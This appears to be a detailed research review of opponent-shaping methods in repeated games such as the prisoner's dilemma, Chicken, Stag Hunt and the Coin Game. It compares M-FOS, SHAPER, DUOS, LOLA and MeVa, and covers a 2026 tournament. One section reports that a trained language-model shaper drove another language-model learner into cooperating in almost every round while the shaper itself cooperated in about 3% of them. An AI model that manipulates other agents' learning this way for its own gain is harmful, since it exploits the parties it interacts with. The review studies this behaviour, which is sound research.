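Comparing M-FOS with M-FOS-H, the variant that works from the last match's moves, gives the most direct measure of how access to the policy affects payoffs. In this comparison, access raised the shaper's payoff by 0.75 and lowered the learner's by the same amount, so the pair's total stayed at 4.96.

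M-FOS-H has difficulty because it has to estimate five probabilities from 20 rounds, and once the learner nearly always cooperates, those rounds contain little evidence of how the learner would behave after defecting. M-FOS-H also resets its memory after every match, so it cannot pool evidence across matches.

SHAPER and DUOS have no access to the learner's policy, but both keep a memory across matches. SHAPER earned 3.53, more than halfway from M-FOS-H to M-FOS, and DUOS earned more than M-FOS. DUOS was also the only entrant to push the learner below the mutual-defection payoff, to 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03 over five seeds. Memory appears to make up for most or all of the missing access, but the comparison isn't controlled, because DUOS and SHAPER also differ from M-FOS in architecture and training.

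In the tournament, the naive learner scored 1.08 against M-FOS, just above the mutual-defection payoff, whereas in Lu and colleagues' experiment it scored below that payoff. The payoffs differ between the two, and the tournament's meta-episodes were half as long, so the opening phase made up a larger share of the score.

Match length also affected SHAPER. Lee and colleagues first trained it as its inventors did, in matches of 100 episodes of 100 rounds, and it earned 3.63 against the kind of naive learner it trained against. The same network earned 2.67 in matches of 50 episodes of 20 rounds. Training in the shorter format raised this to an average of 2.97 over three seeds, still below the pass mark of 3.15 that Lee and colleagues had set in advance, but they entered SHAPER anyway and flagged the shortfall. The version they entered did better against the tournament's learner, which takes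 a single exact step per match, than against the learners it had trained on.

COALA-PG* earned only 0.09 more than the learner, but this is weak evidence about the method Meulemans and colleagues designed. Lee and colleagues rebuilt it without released code and trained their version on meta-episodes of only 20 short matches. In a check against the original pure-shaping experiment, the rebuilt version reached returns of 1.38 and 1.40, far above the pass mark of 0.40. It could exploit the learners it had trained on, but lost most of that ability against a different learner in a longer match.

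The two gradient shapers in the table assume that their opponent is a naive learner, which is true only in this pairing. POLA-OM* earned 3.75, only 0.13 less than M-FOS, without meta-training and with an opponent model that it had to fit to observed moves. A meta-learned shaper's advantage over gradient methods is therefore smaller against a naive learner than Lu and colleagues' comparison with LOLA suggests. LOLA-OM earned less than POLA-OM*, but its combined total with the learner was the highest in the table, at 5.50 out of a possible 6. Reciprocator, which also updates its policy during play, was the only method to earn less than the learner.

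### The game decides how much there is to take

A naive learner can lose a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma because a shaper can exploit its cooperation. In other games, a shaper has different opportunities.

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, both players get 0 if they swerve. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 100. M-FOS averaged 0.97 and the learner −1.03, so M-FOS drove straight almost all the time while the learner swerved. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so their combined average of −0.06 means they crashed in about 3 rounds out of 10,000.

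LOLA did nearly as well, scoring 0.94 to the learner's −0.97, because this result takes little shaping. Swerving is the learner's best reply to a player who is certain to drive straight, so a player that always drove straight would get the same concession without any model of learning. The tournament's version, where a crash scores 0 and a lone swerver gets 1, produced the same pattern. M-FOS scored 3.91 and SHAPER 3.92, and the learner got 0.98 against each, about what it could have guaranteed by always swerving.

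In matching pennies, either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. The learner loses when its gradient pulls it away from that even mix. M-FOS won 0.20 per round by repeatedly favouring one side, letting the learner start to counter it, and switching before the learner had finished adjusting. LOLA drifted towards the even mix, where neither player can exploit the other, and won only 0.02.

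In the tournament, M-FOS won 0.47 per round from the learner at matching pennies, more than twice its 2022 score. The learner's step size may be the reason. It was ten times that of the learners M-FOS trained on, and a learner that takes larger steps swings further from the even mix. M-FOS-H won 0.40, DUOS 0.19 and SHAPER 0.13. SHAPER still finished first in that game's tournament, so its lead must have come from the other pairings.

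In Stag Hunt, a shaper gains nothing by exploiting the learner. Two stag hunters get 4 each, and a player can score more than its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gets it only 3. M-FOS averaged 3.93 to the learner's 3.94, and SHAPER averaged 3.82 to the learner's 3.85. Both shapers steered the learner to the best outcome for both players.

DUOS played Stag Hunt with the update rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 3.36 per round to the learner's 2.49. This was still 0.57 less than M-FOS earned by coordinating. A shaper that has learned to exploit learners in one game can therefore lower its own payoff by doing the same in a game where coordination earns more.

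The Coin Game is the only test here with large neural networks on both sides. The learner uses PPO and starts from scratch. Its payoffs are totals over a meta-episode of 16 episodes.

| Coin Game | M-FOS | Naive learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| Lee and colleagues' rerun, 2026 | 70.89 | −75.00 | −4.11 |

Two PPO learners playing each other score 4.25 each. Lee and colleagues ran the original code from three seeds, and two of the three passed thresholds set at roughly three quarters of the 2022 figures. They reported that M-FOS was stronger than in its own paper. Their tournament version, which plays a game with a fifth move for standing still, scored even higher, with totals of 113.55, 105.21 and 75.94 for the three seeds.

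The two rows also differ in the pair's total reward. A player who takes a coin of its own colour adds 1 to the total. Taking the other's coin earns the player 1 but takes 2 from the other player, so it lowers the total by 1. In 2022 the players took about 20 more coins of their own colour than of the other's. Lu and colleagues found that the learner became more likely to pick up its own coins during the meta-episode, which is how M-FOS benefits. In the rerun, the players took slightly more of the other's coins than of their own, so M-FOS's larger gain came with a net loss for the pair.

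Neither experiment separates the effect of shaping from a trained player's head start in skill. Khan and colleagues' control with a pretrained learner suggests that skill explains only a small part of SHAPER's advantage in this game. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report the same control for M-FOS.

SHAPER exploited the PPO learner the most in the tournament, earning 0.534 per step to the learner's −0.754. M-FOS earned 0.411 to the learner's −0.447. DUOS earned 0.230 to −0.216, but Lee and colleagues found that its learned rule had become an ordinary policy-gradient update, with multipliers between 0.99 and 1.00, so it outscored the learner in the Coin Game without shaping it.

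### A language model as the shaper

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether one language model can shape another by playing against it. Its method, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each copy reads a description of the game and replies with a single token, such as C or D. The researchers used PPO to train only a small set of added weights in each copy.

The two players differ in what they read and when they learn:

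- The naive learner's prompt gives the rules and the outcome of the last round. It updates after every episode of 20 rounds, to raise its payoff in that episode.
- The shaper's prompt also gives a running count of how often each of the four outcomes has occurred since the trial began. A trial lasts five episodes, and the shaper updates only at the end of it, to raise its total payoff over all five.

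The researchers trained each pair for 200 to 300 epochs, with five games in parallel, and ran the main shaping experiments with five seeds. The scores come from 100 more games that each pair played after training. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner |
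|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than any M-FOS achieved. The payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in about 3% of them. A fixed extortionate strategy could earn at most about 3.67 in this game, because the learner stops gaining from cooperation once the shaper cooperates in return less than a third of the time.

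During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it step by step until it was taking almost everything. By then the learner should have been better off defecting, but it kept cooperating. One likely reason is that a policy-gradient learner learns only from the moves it makes, and a learner that cooperates almost every time has very few defections to learn from.

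Unlike the M-FOS averages, these scores measure only where the learner ended up and leave out the early episodes in which the shaper had to reward it. DUOS's last match against its naive learner, 4.39 to about 0.56 in the tournament's payoffs, is a closer comparison. The published training procedure also has no step that resets the learner between trials, and the final test pairs each shaper with the learner it trained beside. M-FOS has to exploit thousands of fresh learners before it performs well, whereas the language-model experiments show a shaper leading one particular learner into a bad position. Whether the trained shaper could do the same to a new learner remains untested.

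The researchers tested whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt was enough to explain its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode, and both still ended at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken the better-informed player got 2.60 and the other 1.38, but this advantage came from the starting policies. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, which changed that player's initial habits, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the other 3.00. The control does not show which part of ShapeLLM is responsible for its success, because the full method also carries its counts over between episodes and optimises the payoff of the entire trial.

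The prisoner's dilemma result held up under several variations. The researchers picked move labels that made the learner start out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in all three cases. Listing the moves in the opposite order gave the shaper 3.99 and the learner 0.02. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score to 3.50, still well above the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the learner earned 0.53.

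This robustness is partly due to tuning. The researchers kept the learner's settings nearly constant but adjusted the shaper's learning rate and other PPO settings between games and opponents. With the moves in the opposite order, both models began by cooperating 99% of the time, and the shaper needed an exploration bonus before it would try defection. In matching pennies, the researchers also cut the learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value because ordinary learners otherwise settled on predictable play, so the score of 0.99 in that game was against a learner that adapts slowly.

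In another experiment, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection under those payoffs. With a shaper, every run reached mutual cooperation, and the learner earned 2.86 per round, compared with 0.10 when the shaper had the ordinary payoffs.

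## Against agents that differentiate through their opponent's learning

The first experiments with LOLA suggested that it was hard to exploit. M-FOS later exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, but with only one of its two outer optimisers.

### Why LOLA looked safe

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent could gain by assuming that its opponent uses LOLA. This second-order LOLA agent differentiates through the opponent's LOLA update, so its model of a LOLA opponent is correct. It averaged −1.17 against LOLA, which averaged −1.14. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −1.04 each, so using second-order LOLA lowered both agents' scores.

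Against a LOLA opponent, a naive learner averaged −1.54 and could have raised its score to −1.04 by switching to LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took these results to suggest that a pair of LOLA agents is stable among learning rules that follow local gradients. They wrote that an adversary using global search might still exploit LOLA, and that some way of doing so should exist unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium learning strategy.

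### One optimiser exploits LOLA and the other cooperates with it

In Lu and colleagues' main results table, M-FOS averages −0.73 against LOLA, which averages −2.09. Under the scoring formula, these averages imply that LOLA cooperated in about 82% of rounds and M-FOS in about 36%. LOLA would have earned more by always defecting.

That table shows the better of two results for M-FOS, one from training with a genetic algorithm and one from training with PPO. The paper's appendix reports them separately, and only the shaper trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The shaper trained with PPO averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, with both cooperating in about 97% of rounds. Against a naive learner, PPO produced the stronger exploiter.

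Mixing the two optimisers' results affects the paper's general claims. Lu and colleagues say that M-FOS scored above mutual cooperation against every opponent except itself. The genetic algorithm did so, scoring −0.745, −0.73 and −0.67 against the three baselines, but PPO fell short against LOLA. They also say that M-FOS pushed both naive learners and LOLA below the mutual-defection payoff, but PPO did this only to the naive learner and the genetic algorithm only to LOLA.

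Lu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that PPO changes the shaper gradually. Once the shaper and LOLA are cooperating, a little more defection may only provoke LOLA into punishing it, so PPO's gradient leads back to cooperation. The genetic algorithm makes large random changes, which can reach a distant strategy even if every small step towards it lowers the shaper's reward. Foerster and colleagues had this kind of global search in mind.

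The −0.73 result shows that a strategy for exploiting this LOLA agent exists, but the paper gives no spread between runs, so it is unclear how often training finds one. The mutual cooperation that PPO reached has better support. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) trained 30 M-FOS models with the original code and settings, and both M-FOS and LOLA averaged −1.02. It does not name the optimiser, but its M-FOS scores are close to the PPO figures throughout. The M-FOS agents in the 2026 tournament were trained with PPO, so the evidence for the exploit comes from the original runs.

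### A shaper that learns gradually

Cooijmans and colleagues also built a shaper of their own, MeVa, which sits between LOLA and M-FOS. M-FOS can jump to any policy at any time, whereas MeVa moves its policy by small gradient steps, as a learner does. The gradient it follows is that of a learned long-run value. With $V_X$ as X's payoff in one inner episode, the long-run value is

$$W_X(x,y) = V_X(x,y) + \gamma\,W_X(x',y')$$

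where $x'$ and $y'$ are the two policies after both players' next updates, and $\gamma$ sets how much later episodes count. A neural network estimates $W_X$ from recorded learning histories. Training reduces the gap between the network's estimate at one pair of policies and the payoff there plus the discounted estimate at the next pair. The agent then updates by $x \leftarrow x + \alpha\nabla_x W_X$. MeVa therefore looks many steps ahead without assuming that the opponent is naive, though it needs to see the opponent's parameters.

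Against a naive learner, MeVa averaged −0.55, close to M-FOS's score. Against LOLA, it averaged −1.15 to LOLA's −1.03, even after training against LOLA. The paper's text says MeVa slightly extorts LOLA, but the scores and the table's caption show LOLA slightly ahead.

| Opponent of LOLA | Its payoff | LOLA's payoff | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 | Lu and colleagues |
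| M-FOS, rerun | −1.02 | −1.02 | Cooijmans and colleagues |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 | Lu and colleagues |
| Another LOLA agent | −1.04 | −1.04 | Foerster and colleagues |
| M-MAML | −1.15 | −1.04 | Lu and colleagues |
| MeVa | −1.15 | −1.03 | Cooijmans and colleagues |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 | Foerster and colleagues |
| Naive learner | −1.54 | −1.28 | Foerster and colleagues |

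Only the score in the first row is above −1. No method here that improves by following a gradient exploited LOLA, including two that trained against it over long horizons. No one has tested MeVa directly against M-FOS. Cooijmans and colleagues left that pairing out because both agents would have to train together, and they saw no clearly fair way to arrange it.

### A tit-for-tat start does not protect a naive learner

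M-MAML's starting policy, usually close to tit-for-tat, did well against naive learners and LOLA, but M-FOS exploited it with either optimiser. M-FOS scored −0.67 to M-MAML's −1.86 when trained with the genetic algorithm, and −0.84 to −1.52 when trained with PPO. M-MAML cooperated in about 93% of rounds in both cases, while M-FOS cooperated in 54% with the genetic algorithm and 71% with PPO.

The payoffs suggest that the good start does not last because retaliating against an extortionate opponent lowers a player's own score, so M-MAML's gradient trains the retaliation out of its policy. LOLA's extra term can preserve the retaliation.

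MeVa did even better against M-MAML, averaging −0.53 while M-MAML averaged −1.99. These figures are close to −0.5 and −2, the limit for a fixed extortionate strategy in this game. The MeVa models in this pairing exploited M-MAML despite having trained only against naive learners. The learning runs lasted 300 updates, compared with 100 for M-FOS, so the opening phase had less weight in the averages.

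### Matching pennies

LOLA's resistance did not carry over to matching pennies. Two LOLA agents settled on an even mix of heads and tails in 98.8% of Foerster and colleagues' runs. M-FOS trained with PPO nevertheless won 0.19 per round from LOLA, about as much as it won from a naive learner, and M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm won 0.10. Cooijmans and colleagues also got 0.19 with their 30 M-FOS models, and MeVa won 0.30. An extortionate strategy cannot work in a zero-sum game, so both shapers must have profited by changing their play as LOLA's policy changed. This is better evidence than the prisoner's dilemma result that LOLA is exploitable, because M-FOS won with both optimisers and a second team reproduced its win.

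The M-MAML scores for matching pennies in Lu and colleagues are unusable because, as Cooijmans and colleagues found, the policies had trained in the first seat and then played in the second. The two seats have opposite aims, so a policy that does well in the first does equally badly in the second. After Cooijmans and colleagues trained M-MAML separately for each seat, it beat naive learners by 0.10 and LOLA by 0.05, and lost to MeVa by only 0.01. The scores for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken do not have this problem because those games are symmetric.

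### In Chicken, the first move can decide the match

LOLA did best against M-FOS in Chicken. In the version that Lu and colleagues used, each player loses 100 in a crash. The table gives each opponent's payoff first and LOLA's second.

| Opponent of LOLA | Lu and colleagues | Cooijmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, random first policy | −0.94, 0.87 | −1.16, 0.79 |
| M-FOS, learned first policy | 0.5, −1.5 | not run |
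| M-MAML | −0.42, 0.40 | 0.78, −0.80 |
| MeVa | not run | −0.23, 0.14 |
| Naive learner | −0.97, 0.94 | −0.40, 0.38 |
| Another LOLA agent | −85.96 each | −1.64 each |

After a single update against most random policies, LOLA drives straight with high probability, which is how it gets a naive learner to swerve. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, so LOLA has already committed to driving straight by the time M-FOS can respond. M-FOS then loses 1 per round if it swerves and 100 if it doesn't, so it swerves.

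Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, and the result reversed. They do not describe that policy, but the scores are consistent with M-FOS driving straight from the first episode and LOLA swerving in the other 99. The two payoffs cancel out unless the players crash, so a combined score of −1.0 means a crash in about one round in 200. LOLA's random starting policy drives straight about half the time, so about half of the first episode's rounds would end in a crash and M-FOS would average −49.5. It would then average 1 in each of the other 99 episodes. The averages over the whole meta-episode would be 0.495 for M-FOS and −1.495 for LOLA, which match the published scores. On this reading, M-FOS accepts a loss of about 50 in the first episode to gain 99 afterwards.

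When two LOLA agents meet, each assumes that the other is a naive learner who will give way. Their average payoff of −85.96 means that they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Lu and colleagues infer that LOLA keeps driving straight whatever its opponent does. This may be because a crash has a payoff of −100, which makes LOLA's first step very long. Such a step can push its probabilities to where the logistic function is almost flat, so that later gradients hardly change them. Cooijmans and colleagues took steps 25 times shorter in this game because of the large payoffs, and their LOLA agents crashed in fewer than 2% of rounds.

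M-MAML's results against LOLA also suggest that the first move matters. M-MAML chooses its own starting policy. In the first experiment it lost to LOLA, but by much less than M-FOS, which started from a random policy. In the second, it had learned an aggressive start and beat LOLA. But an agent can win without choosing its start. M-FOS beat M-MAML by 0.86 to −1.08 from a random first policy, probably because M-MAML goes on learning naively and gives way.

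Anyone who runs a match in Chicken should therefore give both players the same right to choose an opening policy, or report the result both ways.

### First meetings in the 2026 tournament

All the M-FOS agents above had trained against the LOLA agent they then played. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER played the gradient shapers LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* without having trained against them.

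*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces POLA, which keeps LOLA's look-ahead but searches for a policy that scores well on it, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the current policy. This is meant to make the update depend on how the policy behaves and much less on how its parameters encode that behaviour.

The table gives average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma, with the entrant's own score first. In this tournament, each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation.

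| Entrant | Against LOLA-OM | Against POLA-OM* |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 1.92, 1.77 | 1.61, 1.59 |
| M-FOS | 1.66, 1.53 | 1.43, 1.36 |
| COALA-PG* | 1.46, 1.37 | 1.36, 1.36 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.36, 1.31 | 1.11, 1.09 |
| DUOS | 2.58, 2.76 | 1.28, 1.48 |
| Naive learner | 2.60, 2.90 | 1.26, 3.75 |
| LOLA-OM | not scored | 1.34, 1.39 |

The four shapers at the top of the table all trained only on naive learners. They earned at least as much as the gradient shapers they met, but the margins were small and both sides did badly. M-FOS and LOLA-OM together earned 3.19 per round, where mutual defection earns 2 and mutual cooperation earns 6, so both cooperated in at most 30% of rounds. In 2022, by contrast, M-FOS either exploited LOLA almost completely or cooperated with it almost perfectly. Even with PPO, its placed score against LOLA was 0.97, compared with 0.33 against LOLA-OM here.

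Against LOLA-OM, the naive learner earned 2.60, while M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained to exploit naive learners, earned only 1.66 and 1.92. LOLA-OM's update assumes a naive opponent and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, so each probably pressed for concessions the other would not make, while the real naive learner made them and shared in the gains. Resisting helped a little more against POLA-OM*, where the naive learner earned only 1.26.

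The meta-learned shapers are not the only cause of defection, however. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* also ended close to mutual defection against each other, and in matches between copies POLA-OM* scored almost as low as the worst entrant. With exact access to the opponent, the same implementation of LOLA reproduced the original cooperative score of −1.04. Estimating the opponent's policy from 20 rounds is one likely cause of the difference. Both methods also update that estimate with only one small step after each match from the second onwards, so it must lag behind a shaper that can change its whole policy at once. Foerster and colleagues had already found that estimation reduced cooperation in the Coin Game, where LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with exact parameters and about 60% with estimated ones.

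DUOS had not trained against a gradient shaper either, yet it and LOLA-OM came close to full cooperation with each other. Its more varied training population may have helped with LOLA-OM, but it did not help against POLA-OM*, which did not reach mutual cooperation with any entrant in the table.

In the tournament's version of Chicken, where always swerving guarantees at least 1, M-FOS and SHAPER scored between 0.11 and 0.38 against the two gradient shapers, which scored between 0.03 and 0.11. Any round without a crash gives the pair at least 5 in total, so the agents crashed in at least 90% of rounds in all four pairings. The M-FOS agent trained against LOLA in 2022 learned to swerve and lose 1 per round. An M-FOS agent trained only against naive learners never needed to swerve, because they always gave way.

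Outcomes were less extreme in the other two games. M-FOS won 0.16 per round from LOLA-OM at matching pennies, nearly as much as it had won from LOLA after training against LOLA, but it lost 0.12 per round to POLA-OM*. In Stag Hunt, M-FOS and SHAPER earned between 3.63 and 3.91 of a possible 4 against the same two opponents.

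## When shapers trained only on naive learners meet each other

Lee and colleagues trained four of the agents in the 2026 prisoner's dilemma tournament only on naive learners: M-FOS, M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG*. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, and mutual defection gives each player 1. M-FOS earned 3.88 per round against the naive learner. Against M-FOS-H, its variant that works from past moves, it earned 1.05 and M-FOS-H earned 1.04, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. The table covers the six pairings among the four agents.

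| Pairing | Payoffs per round | Sum | Largest possible share of rounds with any cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and M-FOS-H | 1.05, 1.04 | 2.09 | 3% |
| M-FOS-H and COALA-PG* | 1.26, 1.13 | 2.39 | 13% |
| M-FOS and COALA-PG* | 1.25, 1.18 | 2.43 | 14% |
| M-FOS-H and SHAPER | 1.38, 1.29 | 2.67 | 22% |
| SHAPER and COALA-PG* | 1.34, 1.36 | 2.70 | 23% |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42, 1.35 | 2.77 | 26% |

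The last column gives the largest share of rounds that can have included cooperation, which is the pair's extra payoff above mutual defection divided by 3. We divide by 3 because a round in which one player cooperates raises the pair's total from 2 to 5, and a round in which both cooperate raises it to 6. Two players who move at random earn about 4.5 per round between them, so two matches of random play out of 50 would account for everything that M-FOS and M-FOS-H earned above mutual defection.

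### Why the skill does not carry over

Alternating reward and defection works for M-FOS against a naive learner because the learner treats M-FOS as fixed and adjusts slowly. A second M-FOS agent can replace its whole policy after every match, so the first has no slow adjustment to exploit.

Training also gave these agents no reason to concede. Naive learners concede under pressure, so the outer optimiser reinforced whatever behaviour applied the most pressure at the right time. None of the four had trained against an opponent that held out as long as it did itself.

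Another possible cause is that two shapers produce pairs of policies that neither network saw in training, and the networks' outputs for these pairs may be poor for both players. M-FOS has a further mismatch with SHAPER, because M-FOS can only take memory-one policies as input and SHAPER remembers the whole meta-episode. Lee and colleagues therefore gave M-FOS a memory-one approximation of SHAPER's play.

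### Two extortioners can only meet at mutual defection

The simplest model of this stand-off has two fixed strategies. Suppose X uses zero-determinant extortion with factor $\chi$ and Y uses it with factor $\psi$, both greater than 1. Each player enforces its own relation between the long-run average payoffs:

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P), \qquad s_Y - P = \psi\,(s_X - P)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

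$$(\chi\psi - 1)\,(s_X - P) = 0$$

Since $\chi\psi$ is greater than 1, $s_X$ must equal $P$, and so must $s_Y$. This holds even if both factors are only slightly above 1. It also holds if one player extorts and the other plays tit-for-tat, whose factor is 1, because the product is still greater than 1.

With payoffs of −3, −2, −1 and 0, an extortioner with a factor of 3 cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after it defects. When two such players meet, each answers the other's cooperation with cooperation 5 times out of 7, so an opening cooperation starts a chain of 3.5 cooperative moves on average. If both open by cooperating, each gains an average of 3.5 points more per match than if both always defected. The gain per round is 0.175 in a match of 20 rounds and 0.035 in a match of 100, and it approaches zero as matches get longer.

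Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, give a more general version. They describe each strategy that enforces a linear relation by a baseline payoff $\ell$ and a slope $\sigma$, so that X enforces

$$s_Y - \ell = \sigma\,(s_X - \ell)$$

Two players with the same baseline both earn that baseline unless both slopes are 1 or both are −1. The baseline is the mutual-defection payoff for an extortionate strategy and the mutual-cooperation payoff for a generous one. A player using a generous strategy bears most of any shortfall from that payoff. With the payoffs above, the generous counterpart of the extortioner with a factor of 3 always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability 2/7 after defection.

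When those two strategies meet, the extortioner averages −1.25 and the generous player −1.75. Both scores are better than the −2 that two extortioners average against each other. For fixed strategies of this kind, the score against a copy is the baseline, which is a reason to judge a shaper by its score against a copy as well as against learners.

### What changes when the strategies can adapt

Mutual defection between two extortioners is not stable if one of them can change strategy. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, a player that switches to always cooperating raises its average from −2 to −1.57. It raises the extortioner's average much more, to −0.71. The choice between extorting and giving way therefore has these payoffs:

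| | Other extorts | Other always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Extort** | −2, −2 | −0.71, −1.57 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1.57, −0.71 | −1, −1 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but would rather give way than have neither do so. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) showed that extortioners and cooperators can coexist in a large population where players copy whatever earns more. For these payoffs, the stable mix is two extortioners to every three cooperators. Other strategies can invade this mix, and none of the equilibria in the paper's analysis of five well-known strategies included extortion.

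Which player concedes depends on how fast each adapts. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also simulated two populations, hosts and the microbes that live in them, playing the iterated game against each other. When both evolved at a similar pace, neither extorted the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts then settled on extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

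A shaper facing a naive learner is in the position of the slow population, because its procedure for picking policies stays fixed while the learner adjusts to those policies. When two shapers with frozen weights meet, neither revises that procedure after a bad result. They do change their policies from match to match, so the two-extortioner equations don't prove that they must end in mutual defection. A network that had learned when to concede could still escape mutual defection during the meta-episode, but the tournament scores show that these networks seldom did.

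In a single large population, extortioners mostly meet each other and hold each other to zero surplus. In the 2012 simulations, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations. Larger populations moved towards strategies that resemble "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

The 2013 analysis found a similar result for strategies that enforce a linear relation. In a very large population, evolution leaves the slope unchanged and, if the slope is positive, raises the baseline until players fully cooperate. Extortioners still helped the population reach cooperation. In a population of defectors, they do as well as constant defectors, so they can spread by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then outperform them. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extortioners from these simulations, average payoffs fell at every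 population size.

These results concern inherited strategies, not neural networks that plan over a meta-episode. But they suggest how a shaper trained only on naive learners would fare if many people adopted it and it often met copies of itself.

### Copies of the same shaper

Lee and colleagues also paired each entrant with a copy from the same training seed. They rescaled the average payoffs in each game so that the best entrant scored 1 and the worst 0.

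| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.970 | 0.774 |
| SHAPER | 0.327 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive learner | 0.031 | 0.848 | 0.101 | 0.900 |
| DUOS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 1.000 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of M-FOS earned less than two naive learners. Only M-FOS-H did worse, so it scored 0. Naive learners usually end up defecting, so a score of 0 probably corresponds to a payoff close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. DUOS's copies averaged about 2.93 per round, which puts SHAPER's score of 0.327 at a payoff of roughly 1.6 per round. SHAPER's copies therefore cooperated with each other more than SHAPER did with M-FOS, but fell well short of mutual cooperation.

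These scores are low because of how M-FOS was trained. M-FOS agents reach almost full cooperation when they learn against each other. DUOS was trained against copies of itself and was the only entrant here whose copies cooperated nearly throughout.

A shared seed did not help M-FOS. Two identical networks respond the same way to the same situation, but each takes its own policy and the other's as different inputs. Unless training rewards them for reaching and keeping a cooperative pair of policies, two players with identical weights just try to gain the same advantage over each other.

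### How the payoffs decide the cost

M-FOS and SHAPER played each other in all five games. The table compares their scores in those matches with their scores against the naive learner. Scores are payoffs per step in the Coin Game and per round in the other games.

| Game | M-FOS against SHAPER | SHAPER against M-FOS | M-FOS against naive learner | SHAPER against naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
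| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.42 | 1.35 | 3.88 | 3.53 |
| Chicken | 0.06 | 0.26 | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.82 |
| Matching pennies | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Coin Game | −0.298 | 0.032 | 0.411 | 0.534 |

The stand-off lowers payoffs most in Chicken. Neither agent got as much as a third of the 1 per round it could have guaranteed by always swerving, and their combined payoff of 0.32 means they crashed in at least 93% of rounds. The scores are consistent with M-FOS swerving alone in about 6% of rounds and SHAPER hardly ever doing so. Lee and colleagues suggest this may come from training only against naive learners.

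In the prisoner's dilemma, two shapers that both hold out miss the gains from cooperation, but each still gets at least the payoff it can guarantee itself. A shaper that never concedes is therefore at less risk there than in Chicken, where two such players get the worst possible result.

In Stag Hunt, both shapers had already learned to lead naive learners to stag, because that outcome also gives the shaper its highest reward. When the shapers meet, each therefore steers towards the outcome that is best for the other. Their combined reward is 7.94 out of a possible 8, higher than the total for either shaper paired with the naive learner.

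Matching pennies has no mutually bad outcome, because one player's loss is the other's gain. SHAPER won 0.35 per round from M-FOS and 0.15 from M-FOS-H, so its skill carried over to some extent. An opponent that remembers earlier matches may be able to anticipate when M-FOS will switch between heads and tails.

In the Coin Game, SHAPER and M-FOS had a combined reward of −0.266 per step, so they took more of each other's coins than of their own. SHAPER averaged just above 0, which is the expected reward for each agent if both take every coin regardless of colour. M-FOS averaged well below 0.

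### Training against exploiters

An agent could prepare for other shapers by practising against opponents that try to exploit it. Lee and colleagues did this with DUOS after its basic training. They repeated the following steps six times:

1. Freeze the current version of DUOS's update rule and train a new exploiter against it. The exploiter is a small network that reads DUOS's exact current policy before each match and picks its own in response, so it has an advantage that no opponent would normally have.
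2. Score the earlier versions of DUOS against all the exploiters so far, and find the mix of exploiters that holds the best of those versions to the lowest score.
3. Train DUOS for 200 more steps. Exploiters drawn from that mix make up 30% of its opponents, and the rest are copies of DUOS, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect by training a new exploiter against the versions of DUOS from before and after this stage. They define exploitability as the exploiter's payoff minus a reference strategy's payoff against the same rule. The reference strategy is an even mix of heads and tails in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

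| | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval |
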